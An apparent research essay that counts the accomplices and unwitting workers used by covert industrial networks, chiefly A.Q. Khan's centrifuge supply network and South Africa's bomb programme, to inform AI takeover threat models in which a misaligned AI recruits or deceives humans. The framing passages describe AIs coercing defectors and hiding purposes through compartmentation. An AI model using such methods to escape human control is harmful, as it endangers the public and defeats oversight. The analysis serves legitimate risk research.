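# How many human accomplices covert industrial networks have needed, and what that implies for AI threat models

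## What counts as an accomplice, and what the counts could show about AI

A covert industrial network is a group of people and firms that makes or supplies physical goods while hiding what they are for. Some of these networks have sold equipment to nuclear weapons programmes, a few have made chemical weapons, and many make illegal drugs. Police, weapons inspectors and historians have reconstructed several networks, sometimes down to names and job titles. We can use this material to ask how many people each network used, and how many of them knew what they were helping to make.

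The answers matter to people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. To make something physical, such a system would need either machines it could operate or people to do the work. Some accounts of AI catastrophe include human helpers. In Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, for example, AIs recruit human allies and get robots built with the help of "(unwitting, or allied) humans". Anyone who turns such a scenario into a threat model (an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which resources) has to estimate how many people it would take.

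In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a larger version of this number, the count of people needed to run the whole industrial base that AI depends on, including mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people today. She wants someone to track the figure as it shrinks, since a threat model looks very different at a million people than at a thousand. Once the figure is down to thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very salient". Lee doubts that it will get that low while robots still need any human help, because the remaining jobs are scattered. A mine in Chile that needs a person for one task in a hundred still needs someone there to do it.

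There is no historical case of anyone keeping a civilisation's machinery running with a thousand helpers. There are historical cases of making one product in secret, which is a much smaller job, but interpreting them takes some care about who counts as a helper and what a headcount can prove.

### Who knows what

Suppose a man orders sixty steel cabinets from a small metal workshop. He says they are for car-park ticket machines, but they will actually hold slot machines in an illegal casino he is fitting out. The workshop's owner notices that the tray at the bottom is the wrong shape for tickets and about right for coins, and that the customer pays in cash and wants no invoice. He concludes that the customer is lying but takes the job anyway. The two machinists who cut and weld the cabinets from the drawing, and the driver who delivers them to a warehouse, never wonder what they are for.

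The customer is the organiser, who knows the whole purpose and directs the others. The workshop owner is a knowing participant, who knows or strongly suspects the real purpose but does not direct the work. The machinists and the driver are unwitting workers, whose labour the network needs but who do not know its purpose. "Accomplice" here covers only organisers and knowing participants. The casino's cabinets therefore took two accomplices and three unwitting workers, so the number of people needed is two or five, depending on whether unwitting workers are counted.

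Real cases are harder to sort than this, mostly because of people like the workshop owner. Bunn (2009), in *Corruption and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes suppliers to Iraq's nuclear programme who helped to forge export papers, and others who apparently believed that their equipment was going to the oil industry. Between them he finds a grey area of sellers who could convince themselves that nothing was wrong despite glaring signs. Many export laws deal with such sellers by forbidding a sale that the exporter "knows or has reason to know" will feed a weapons programme. That standard is broader than the one used here. A salesman who should have been suspicious, but wasn't, may have broken the law, but he still counts here as an unwitting worker. Usually only he can report what he thought at the time, and he has every reason to claim innocence. The split between accomplices and unwitting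 workers is therefore less certain than their combined total in nearly every case.

An organiser can also keep people unwitting on purpose through compartmentation, which means dividing work so that each person knows only a part of it. This can work on a very large scale. Many workers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, learned what they had been doing from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. However, the project had wartime government backing and an army to guard its sites, which a smuggler lacks. The modern extreme is the tasker, a person hired online by a human or an AI agent to do a single job, who may never see any other part of the work.

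Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, make the lie easier because an order for them has a plausible innocent explanation. Two examples recur in the cases. One is equipment for making uranium centrifuges. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is useless in a bomb, as PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* explains, and a weapons programme that uses uranium must remove most of that part. A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier, unwanted atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in the useful kind. Each machine achieves very little, so a plant needs thousands of them, and somebody has to order thousands of sets of precision parts. The other example is the chemical precursor, an ingredient used to make another chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the OPCW, which oversees the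 treaty, applies the word to any reactant used at any stage of producing a toxic chemical. Drug enforcement agencies use it similarly for the ingredients of illegal drugs. Many precursors have everyday industrial uses.

An organiser cannot easily buy or disguise tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that written instructions do not convey. Lee thinks that if everyone in the computer chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know which setting a particular machine needs. Cotra sees tacit knowledge as less of an obstacle. She argues that AI developers will have a strong commercial reason to train their systems on this sort of know-how, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do a new job badly at first and then improve by trial and error.

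Bunn gives an example of what such knowledge is worth. Iraq had already paid one German engineer for centrifuge drawings, stolen components and personal assistance. It then paid a second, Karl-Heinz Schaab, whose more advanced designs and on-site technical help sped up the programme "by many months, if not years". This matters for a headcount because people with scarce skills tend to be those whom the organiser has to let in on the secret. Someone who has built centrifuges will recognise one, whereas a network can easily find a truck driver and tell him nothing.

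### Why the counts disagree

The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce is about 125,000 people. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, traces it to a postwar personnel report, which gives 125,310 employees at the peak in mid-1944. But the same report shows that the project hired roughly 610,000 people by the end of 1946, because workers left constantly. Construction of the Hanford plutonium works lost a fifth of its workers in an average month. Excluding everyone hired after August 1945, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project while it was making the wartime bombs, though some of them may have been hired twice. His graph shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed.

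None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things. The peak is close to the number of jobs that had to be filled at one time, so it is the better figure for estimating how small the project could have been. The running total is more useful for estimating how many chances the project had to leak, because it is close to the number of people who could have taken something out of the site at some point.

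Headcounts of criminal networks come from the investigators who pursued them, so they depend on how far the investigation had got. *Do all the pieces matter?* (Berlusconi, 2012) compares the records of one case, in which police in Lecco and Milan investigated a group belonging to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, between 2000 and 2006, chiefly over drug trafficking. The wiretap records contain conversations among 182 people. The arrest warrant mentions 146 of them, and the trial judgment mentions 89, not all of whom were convicted. The people who dropped out were mostly on the edge of the group. In the wiretap network, they had an average of 1.1 contacts, compared with 4.4 for those who appeared in the judgment. Most of those who appeared only in the wiretaps were retail drug sellers or buyers, or people who supported the traffickers.

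Leaving those people out is a problem when counting helpers. But the wide count is also flawed, because some of the 182 were customers, who do not help produce anything. *Using social network analysis to study crime* (Bright, Brewer and Morselli, 2021) describes this as a trade-off in all such records. Early files include more people but contain many errors, while later files are more accurate but leave people out. In practice, the network includes only the people who appear in the police or court file.

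The smaller number is sometimes the better one to use. Diviák (2019), in *Key aspects of covert networks data collection*, cites a study of the Toronto 18, a Canadian terrorist group named after the 18 people prosecutors charged. The study added 22 others who were involved but not charged. The original 18 were mostly the operational side of the group, while the larger set also included its ideological side, so someone asking who did the practical work might well count only the 18.

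Convictions are the worst measure of how many people took part in a network. In 2007 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, published a dossier on the nuclear supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. AFP reported that the dossier put 40 people in the network and that only a few of them were in prison. Bunn gives two reasons why so many participants served little or no time. Prosecutors often lacked evidence they could show in open court, and several countries' export laws were so weak that the sales had been legal.

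Everything so far concerns people whom some investigator had noticed. Researchers who use other kinds of data keep finding people missing from investigators' files. *Assessing the missing data problem in criminal network analysis* combined police data on known offenders with DNA from unknown offenders, and the networks grew. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) searched millions of trade records and found nuclear procurement networks in Pakistan and India that were larger than earlier work had documented. Bright and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of criminal networks and found that missing data was the most commonly reported problem, appearing in 46 of them. Wang Ngai Yeung, who wrote *Garbage in garbage out?* (2025) with Riccardo Di Clemente and Renaud Lambiotte, told Northeastern University that missing data is "still the biggest problem" for police trying to break up such networks.

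Bunn says no one knows whether the documented cases of nuclear corruption are nearly all of them or only a small fraction. Diviák reports the argument that every covert network researchers have studied is a failure, because somebody uncovered it, and that successful ones may look quite different. He answers that a network can reach its goal, perhaps for years, and fall apart later. That seems right, and it means a network that eventually collapsed can still be evidence of how many people a job took. But it doesn't tell us about the networks that reached their goal and were never caught, which might have been smaller or just luckier.

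### Three things "bound" could mean

Suppose a network with 40 accomplices made what it set out to make. One could interpret 40 in at least three ways as a limit on how many accomplices an AI would need, and these interpretations require very different evidence.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a successful network's count is an upper limit on how many accomplices the task requires. If 40 were enough, the minimum is no higher than 40, given the same money, skills, official protection and supply of unwitting workers. One success establishes this limit but doesn't show whether 12 accomplices would have been enough. If the file lists 40 but omits another 30, the limit is actually 70, and an analyst who relies on the file will think the job was easier than it was.

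The success of a network of 40 does not by itself show that fewer people would have failed, though people often infer this. The organiser may have recruited relatives as a favour, or middlemen may have added other middlemen whom the work did not require. Showing that 40 was the minimum would take further evidence, such as smaller groups that tried the same task and failed for lack of people, or an account of the work that shows why none of the jobs could have been combined or dropped. Each unneeded member included in the count makes the minimum look higher. Treating the count as a minimum is also the most reassuring reading for AI, because a high minimum would mean that a misaligned system could not succeed with only a few recruits.

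The number may instead be a guide to exposure, the point at which outsiders able to act learn what the network is doing. On this reading, it does not limit what is possible but helps estimate how long the secret is likely to last, assuming that each extra person who knows is one more who might confess, boast or get arrested over something else. The most relevant count is then everyone who was ever an accomplice, including those who left. Unwitting workers carry less risk, but still some, since a machinist may one day wonder about the coin tray. Undiscovered networks are a bigger problem for this reading than for the other two, because estimating how often a secret shared by 40 people gets out requires knowing how many such secrets there were, and the records hold mainly the ones that got out.

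## The A.Q. Khan nuclear supply network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, spent years buying centrifuge parts abroad for his own country and then began selling centrifuges to others. By the end, he and his partners could offer a customer nearly everything needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, called the network unique in this respect. He had just edited the International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier that is the source of the often-quoted figure of 40 members. The network's largest job was an enrichment plant for Libya, which it never finished.

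### From buying to selling

In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. His employers let him visit Urenco's plant at Almelo although he had no clearance, and in 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to secret centrifuge designs that the plant wanted translated. He left for Pakistan in December 1975. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Laufer considers the contacts more important than the technology for what came later.

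In 1976 the Pakistani government gave Khan his own laboratory, later named Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), to enrich uranium. Pakistan could not make most of the centrifuge parts, so he ordered them from Europe. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes suppliers who needed little persuading. No law forbade the sale of unfinished rotor tubes (the rotor is the part of a centrifuge that spins), so two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 of them after their government had asked them not to. Other helpers were friends from Khan's student days in Berlin and Delft.

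In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. KRL was also moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to a faster model, the P-2, which left it with spare P-1s. Iran became the first known buyer. It has admitted buying centrifuge technology through an intermediary in 1987, and more machines and parts in the 1990s. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, later told Malaysian police about one of these deals. He said he had forwarded two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that the Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases (Inspector General of Police, Malaysia, 2004).

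Khan also seems to have made Iraq an offer in 1990, which the Iraqis turned down because they suspected an American trap. The North Korean deal is harder to establish. Khan visited the country at least 13 times, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, acknowledged in his memoirs that nuclear secrets had gone there. North Korea denied buying any enrichment technology.

Libya approached Khan in 1997. It first received 20 complete P-1s and parts for 200 more, and in 2000 it ordered 10,000 P-2s. Each P-2 has roughly 100 components, so the order required about a million parts. Khan and his partners set out to have them made outside Pakistan, which meant that a group of dealers had to organise manufacturing. Khan also lost his position at KRL in March 2001, when Musharraf forced him to retire. The number of people Khan needed therefore depended heavily on the customer. Iran's two containers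 required access to discarded machines and a man in Dubai to forward them, while Libya's order required workshops on several continents.

### The core members

Much of the public information about each person's role comes from Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police. He had every reason to shift blame onto others, but investigators in several countries followed up the names he gave, and the American government later reached its own conclusions. The US Department of State's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) lists 13 people as having "knowingly aided or abetted" a country's attempt to acquire nuclear material outside international inspection. That comes close to the definition of an accomplice, although the notice gives no evidence against any of them. The notice appears in the table as the US list.

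| Member | Part in the network | Evidence of what he knew |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan, Pakistan | Made the deals; supplied designs and contacts | Confessed in 2004, later retracted; US list |
| B. S. A. Tahir, Dubai | Ran shipments and payments; placed the Malaysian order | Described his own role to police; US list |
| Friedrich Tinner, Switzerland | Obtained components from European firms | Worked with Khan from the 1980s, by Tahir's account |
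| Urs Tinner, his son | Supervised production in Malaysia | Knew the parts were for Libya, according to Malaysian police |
| Marco Tinner, his other son | Supplied machines to the Malaysian factory | Under investigation in three countries by 2007 |
| Gotthard Lerch, a German in Switzerland | Tried to obtain parts for a workshop in Libya, by Tahir's account | US list |
| Gerhard Wisser, a German in South Africa | Owned the engineering firm that employed Geiges | US list |
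| Daniel Geiges, a Swiss in South Africa | Engineer on a small enrichment plant for Libya | Admitted on television that he knew the destination; US list |
| Johan Meyer, South Africa | His firm, Trade Fin, worked on the same plant | Reportedly traded information for his release; US list names only his firm |
| Peter Griffin, a Briton in France | Planned the workshop in Libya, by Tahir's account | US list; denies involvement |
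| Selim Alguadis and Gunas Jireh, Turkey | Supplied electrical and metal equipment, by Tahir's account | Alguadis is on the US list; Jireh died in 2004 |
| Heinz Mebus, Germany | Took part in talks on selling designs to Iran, by Tahir's account | Died in 1992 |

Khan and Tahir are the clearest organisers, but there may have been others. Malaysian police described a loose network without a rigid hierarchy, and Fitzpatrick says some middlemen started deals on their own. In a 2005 study reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the American analysts David Albright and Corey Hinderstein placed leaders of the network in at least six countries besides Pakistan.

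Geiges became an accomplice without anyone recruiting him as one, which shows how a person can move from one tier to another. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) quotes from the journalist Steve Coll's interviews with Geiges and Griffin. Geiges said he realised two years into the manufacturing that the customers must be in the Middle East. He was three years from retirement, and he thought that if he went to the authorities he might lose his job and part of his pension, or make a fool of himself if the deal turned out to be legal. So he kept working. He had enough training to work out for Coll that the plant would make about one bomb's worth of material a year, and he consoled himself that Libya would need two centuries to catch up with Israel.

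Griffin is harder to classify. He has said he sold Pakistan everything that could legally be sold, and he told Coll that the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick". But he denies any part in the sales to other countries. British and Emirati investigators closed their cases without charging him, and he won damages from a London newspaper that had reported that he had been convicted in Malaysia.

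### What the totals measure

Fitzpatrick gives the best-known count as "some 40 individuals publicly identified as having worked with Khan", but he warned that some associates seemed to have escaped notice. Working with Khan also covers more than selling to Libya or Iran. Several of the men Breivik and Toft discuss, such as the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos and the German Ernst Piffl, were tried for exports to Pakistan itself.

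A stricter count of accomplices in the foreign sales starts with the 13 people on the US list and adds the three Tinners, Meyer, Mebus and Jireh, for a total of 19. The evidence against several, including Griffin, his son Paul and two Malaysians, is weak or contested, so 15 to 20 is a fair range for the accomplices whom officials have named.

This range probably leaves out people inside KRL. Somebody at the laboratory must have helped to remove the old centrifuges, and the US list has only two Pakistanis besides Khan. Pakistani investigators questioned between 11 and 25 KRL staff, depending on the source, and held most of them for some weeks. Prosecutors charged none of them, and being questioned is poor evidence of guilt. If all 25 had been accomplices, the total would pass 40.

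The counts of companies are even weaker evidence of who knew. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, said in March 2006 that the agency had found 30 companies in 30 countries, which he did not name. Fitzpatrick gave a similar figure, "at least 30", but his included middlemen as well as firms. A company can be counted in such a total for selling a machine in good faith. Breivik and Toft discuss four firms, two German-owned and two South Korean, that supplied metal to the Malaysian factory or equipment to Libya. They think that probably only one had any idea what it was involved in. Four executives of the Japanese company Mitutoyo pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia, but their pleas do not show that they knew about a Libyan bomb.

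Documents and equipment in Libya led investigators to at least six workshops, each specialising in different parts. Breivik and Toft judge that "only a few persons in each workshop" knew what the parts were for. If "a few" means two or three, six workshops had 12 to 18 such people, most of whom are probably already among the 19. Only the Malaysian workshop has a published headcount.

### The factory in Malaysia

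Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, was a machine shop in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Its parent company, Scomi, worked mainly for the oil industry, and its largest shareholder was a son of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, who became prime minister in 2003. Scomi set up the factory in 2001 to fill an order Tahir had brought. The manager told reporters that this order made up 80 percent of the factory's first-year turnover, according to an AFP story in Dawn.

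The police valued the order at about 13 million ringgit, the Malaysian currency, which matches the US$3.4 million reported by the Taipei Times (2004) at the exchange rate of the time. Laufer, and Breivik and Toft, describe it as a $13 million contract for 25,000 centrifuge components, but somebody evidently mistook ringgit for dollars. The order was probably also for more than 25,000 components. That figure is probably what investigators found on the ship, since the parts that the police list as seized on their way to Libya add up to 25,442. A report by the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organisation, as summarised by Dawn, put SCOPE's share at up to 15 percent of all the components sought for Libya, or around 150,000.

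SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff. The manager said 15 contractors did the work on Tahir's order and left when it was complete. Even if the two groups did not overlap, the factory needed no more than about 45 people.

The police concluded that only Tahir and Urs Tinner knew about Libya, and that the staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, as Tahir had told the company. Tahir had placed Tinner in the factory as a technical consultant. Tinner collected his drawings as soon as a component was finished and deleted the copies on the factory's computer. He said this was to protect trade secrets, and the staff accepted it. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him. Experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the seized parts and could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge.

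American and European officials doubted this, telling reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and would have few uses outside enrichment. In 2009 the US sanctions list included two Malaysians, Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban and Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain. Business Recorder's *Malaysia Scomi names managers; chief executive in US probe* (2009) identified Zain as Scomi's chief executive. Scomi maintained that it had been deceived. The US Department of State's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011) ended the sanctions against Zain without giving a reason.

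Both accounts have weaknesses. The police were investigating a company that belonged largely to their prime minister's son, and they spent much of their published account arguing that SCOPE had broken no law. The Americans accused two men without publishing their evidence, then dropped the sanctions on one of them. However, the dispute is about managers, and nobody has produced evidence that the machinists knew what their work was for. SCOPE's part of the job took two accomplices on the police account and four on the American one. On either account, some 40 other people could do the work without knowing its purpose.

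The company's lack of curiosity helped the network. A spokeswoman said that the customer never told SCOPE what the parts were for and that SCOPE never asked. The company's only check was a contract clause that protected it against liability for any illegal activity.

### Watched for a quarter of a century

Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep following his activities. In 1979 the Washington Post named him as the engineer who had left Almelo with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for nuclear espionage, but he won his appeal in 1985 because he had never properly received the summons. Most of the middlemen who worked for him in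 the 1990s had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan.

Khan's buying operation was therefore exposed almost from the start. It survived because the governments that knew about it chose not to stop it or lacked the legal means. The United States wanted Pakistan as an ally after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and it waived its nuclear sanctions for most of the 1980s. Intelligence agencies preferred to keep gathering information. They also missed the most important change, which was that Khan had begun buying for other countries. They noticed that he was ordering twice as much as Pakistan needed, but could not explain it because they believed Pakistan was his only customer.

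German foreign intelligence had at least one source among Khan's suppliers. At the end of his trial in 1998, Piffl let slip that he had been helping the agency track Pakistan's purchases. Khan still kept sending orders to Piffl's firm until 2001, either because he never heard about the admission or because he had no better supplier. The Germans learned from this correspondence about a shipment that Slebos was to arrange, and the authorities intercepted it.

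A more damaging informant may have been at the centre of the Libyan deal. In early 2007 Breivik and Toft could report only speculation that the Tinners had made an arrangement with the CIA. Two years later Urs Tinner said on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment to Libya. According to the Malaysian police, he was one of the two men who knew where SCOPE's parts were going. If he was telling the truth about the tip-off, he was informing on the other man.

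The shipment left Malaysia for Dubai, where Tahir put it on a German-owned freighter, the BBC China. Intelligence agencies tracked it, and on 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers. They overlooked one lot of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya the following March. Tahir told police that he had forwarded another consignment, from Alguadis, two weeks after the seizure, and that it arrived without trouble.

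In December 2003 Libya gave up its weapons programmes and began disclosing its purchases. Tahir gave the Malaysian police his list of middlemen. Musharraf detained Khan only after Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, warned him that the United States was about to go public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and received a pardon within a day. The US Department of State's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) notes that he later retracted the confession.

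By February 2007, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about 15 people. The sentences ranged from fines to a little over seven years for a German middleman who had falsified export papers. Slebos got four months and appealed. Malaysia never tried Tahir. It held him under a law that allowed indefinite detention and released him in June 2008, according to the Taipei Times (2008). South African prosecutors dropped all charges against Meyer after six days, which led to speculation that he had agreed to talk. Wisser and Geiges pleaded guilty in South Africa in 2007 and 2008 and received suspended sentences. A German court convicted Lerch in 2008, and a Swiss court convicted all three Tinners in 2012.

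These verdicts established beyond reasonable dispute that six core members were guilty. They revealed less about who else knew, because most of the cases ended in plea bargains and prosecutors did not have to present their full evidence.

### What Pakistan's government knew

Pakistan's official position is that Khan acted alone, for money, without his military or civilian superiors knowing. Musharraf said he had long suspected Khan but received no proof from the Americans until the autumn of 2003. He also argued that most of what Khan sold was knowledge, which nobody can detect in transit.

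Breivik and Toft answer this by pointing to the hardware. Used centrifuges left Pakistan in containers, and uranium gas for Libya left by air. The army guarded KRL, which had access to cargo planes and faced no customs inspection. At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, KRL staff handed out a brochure for nuclear technology and told a journalist that the government had approved everything on offer for export.

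The testimony about individual officials is contradictory. Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador, says that the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, told him in 1991 of an understanding to help Iran's nuclear programme in return for oil and weapons. Beg denies ever controlling Khan, but admits that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when the dealings with Iran were under way, said that the military must have known, and that Beg had kept her out of KRL. Each of them had an interest in blaming someone else. Khan could have settled some of this, but the Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that Pakistan still would not let the United States or the IAEA question him.

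Fitzpatrick treats state involvement as a matter of degree, ranging from Khan's purchases for Pakistan, which the government authorised and paid for, to the sales to Libya, which were almost entirely private. Breivik and Toft find it implausible that the exports went ahead without at least tacit acceptance from some powerful official. These views are compatible. The evidence that officials accepted the exports is stronger for Iran than for Libya, because Beg admits knowing that centrifuges had changed hands.

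Any Pakistani officer who knew what was in a crate and let it leave was a knowing participant, so 19 is too low if there were many such officers. The state also did work that the network's members did not have to repeat. KRL had spent years and much public money getting the stolen designs to work, and it had built up the surplus that Khan sold. Pakistani security also shielded Khan so well that Dutch prosecutors saw no way to serve him with a new summons and dropped their case. A private group with the same 19 people would have had a much harder job without this backing.

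### What Libya received

Libya never had a working enrichment plant. It received the 20 complete P-1s, parts for 200 more, and two sample P-2s, one of which was unfit for use with uranium gas. It had between 1.5 and 1.9 tons of the gas, of the 20 tons it had ordered. It also had documents for a bomb design, apparently with some important details missing, and machines for its own workshop.

The network was far from being able to supply the 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. SCOPE made stationary parts, which are easier to produce than the ones that spin. The Institute for Science and International Security could not identify any workshop with a contract for the steel rotors, and it thought the network had struggled to find one. The small plant Geiges worked on never left South Africa.

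Fitzpatrick said in 2007 that Libya could possibly have had a bomb by then if its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had not given up the programme. Somebody would have had to make the rotors, and Libyans would have had to assemble and run the machines. None of the counts of Khan's network include the customer's own people. Tahir said that Griffin had twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to operate a single lathe.

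Iran got further than Libya with less help from the network. The network sold it components for roughly 500 P-1 centrifuges, which by Albright and Hinderstein's estimate could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. When inspectors arrived in 2003, Iran was finishing a linked group of 164 centrifuges, which its own engineers had built. A dozen or two accomplices were therefore enough to sell a government parts that gave it a head start. It is unknown whether they could also have delivered a finished plant, because they had not done so six years after Libya first approached them.

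## South Africa's secret nuclear weapons factory

South Africa built its own uranium enrichment plant, whereas Libya tried to buy one and never got it running. Between 1979 and 1989, South Africa used the uranium to make six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. It then dismantled them all, disclosed them in 1993, and let inspectors into the buildings, so the figures for how many people worked on them are unusually clear. Only about 20 people built the devices at the main factory, but that number is misleading on its own.

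### The factory

David Albright's 1994 report for the Institute for Science and International Security describes a factory called Circle, which the state arms company, Armscor, opened near Pretoria in 1981. In the early 1980s the programme employed about 100 people. About 40 worked directly on weapons, including the 20 who built the devices, and the other 60 worked in security and administration. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, about half of them in weapons work.

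J. W. de Villiers, who probably led the programme in the 1970s, said that only three engineers did some of the earliest research. In 1972 and 1973 a small team from the Atomic Energy Board, the state's nuclear research body, worked under tight security at an Armscor explosives plant near Cape Town. An Armscor official doubted that the plant's managers knew what the team was doing.

The three engineers and the 20 people at Circle relied on other people's work, so using either number alone in a threat model would understate how many people the program needed. The three engineers were part of a whole division of the board. According to the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), which surveyed former staff, an average of about 70 people worked on nuclear explosives there between 1971 and 1980. The division already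 had nuclear scientists and engineers because it had spent the 1960s developing a power reactor. The 20 people at Circle could not have finished a single device without uranium made by others.

### The industry beneath it

Albright considers getting the uranium or plutonium the hardest part of building a bomb. South Africa's enrichment plant ran seven days a week, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* puts its staff at 250, working in three shifts. That is more than twelve times the number who built devices at Circle.

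The government had started its enrichment research in secret, in a warehouse in central Pretoria. By 1970 so many people and organisations knew of it that the government announced the plant and hid only its purpose, saying the uranium was for commercial use. This was partly true, because the plant also made fuel for a research reactor, so we can't easily say which of the 250 were accomplices. Many foreigners suspected the plant's real purpose as soon as they heard of it, and the people who ran it had better grounds for suspicion. But the Pretoria survey did not include them, so we don't know how many guessed.

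The plant in turn relied on two decades of civilian work. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* dates the Atomic Energy Board to 1948. Horton (1999) reports in *Out of (South) Africa* that more than ninety South African scientists and technicians trained at American nuclear research sites. The United States also supplied the research reactor and, until the mid-1970s, its fuel. The South Africans still needed years of trial and error to make their enrichment process work, and the government kept paying for it. Circle itself cost only about $3 million a year to run in the early 1980s, and $6 million to $7 million by the end, at 1994 exchange rates.

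Private companies supplied parts, materials and services. Buys (2011), in a paper for the *Workshop on Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation*, places Circle in the middle of a hierarchy, with Armscor and the armed forces above it and other state bodies, subcontractors, agents and brokers below. These suppliers were useful because buying an ordinary commercial part costs far less than developing one and making a few copies. Three of them, Johan Meyer, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, appear in the previous section, and all three had done business with the South African enrichment programme before they worked for Khan's network.

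The programme also had helpers abroad. South Africa set up secret buying networks in Europe and the United States, and it worked with Israel on arms for years, although Albright thinks the evidence is against significant Israeli help with bomb design. Nobody has published a count of the foreign helpers. When South Africa invited the IAEA in 1993, it barred the inspectors from investigating foreign suppliers, because the answers could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley, who was one of the inspectors, describes this condition in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020).

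### Everyone who was ever involved

The University of Pretoria survey estimates that about 400 people worked directly on the programme over its lifetime, from 1970 to 1993. This total covers everyone employed in the Atomic Energy Board's explosives division or at Circle, including secretaries and security staff. It leaves out the enrichment plant, the rest of the board and the rest of Armscor, which had 26,248 employees in 1989.

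*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives a much higher estimate of about 1,000 people over the programme's lifetime, with about 400 at its peak. These numbers come from a trade journalist's 1993 reports, and the paper does not specify who is included. Since 400 is the lifetime total in one source and the peak in the other, the two sources probably count different groups. The larger total might include some of the enrichment staff.

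The sources disagree even about Circle alone. The Pretoria survey puts the staff at about 70 in the early 1980s and 230 in 1989, compared with Albright's 100 and 300. To support its 1989 figure, the survey extrapolates from the 115 former staff whose answers it could use, 64 of whom were working in the programme that year. If the same proportion held for all 400, the staff numbered about 223 in 1989. This assumes that the lifetime total of 400 is right. If Albright's 300 is the correct figure for 1989, the same proportion implies a lifetime total of about 540.

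According to the survey's figures, the programme employed fewer than twice as many people in total as it did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's total during the war was roughly four times its peak staff. South African staff stayed for seven and a half years on average, so the programme had relatively few former employees who could talk.

Most of the 400 were probably accomplices in the sense used here, although they were working for their own government. All of Circle's staff had top secret clearances, and only people on the project could enter the building. A strict need-to-know rule limited what each person learned. Only about a quarter of those surveyed said they had acquired knowledge specific to nuclear weapons, but someone can know that a factory makes bombs without knowing how the bombs work. Two-thirds of the respondents missed the programme after it ended, which the survey links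 to their pride in having worked on it.

South Africa let hundreds of people in on the secret, whereas officials have named only 15 to 20 accomplices in Khan's foreign sales. The job may not have required hundreds, because a government that can vet its employees and prosecute them for talking has little reason to keep the number low. Circle's staff roughly tripled in the 1980s, even though the government decided in 1985 to stop at seven devices. By the end of the decade, Armscor was also researching more advanced weapons there and expanding into conventional ones. The figure of 100 from the early 1980s is a better guide to what the original job needed, but it may be too low, because Kelley says most of the usable weapons were finished in 1988 and 1989.

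### What secrecy required and what it cost

Only native-born South Africans with no other citizenship could get a clearance for Circle. About three-quarters of the people surveyed had come from government or semi-government bodies, including the police, the armed forces and Armscor. Many of the youngest had studied on bursaries from the Atomic Energy Board or from Kentron, the Armscor company that ran Circle, and their contracts required them to work for their sponsor afterwards. A private network would struggle to find recruits it could vet and hold to a contract in this way.

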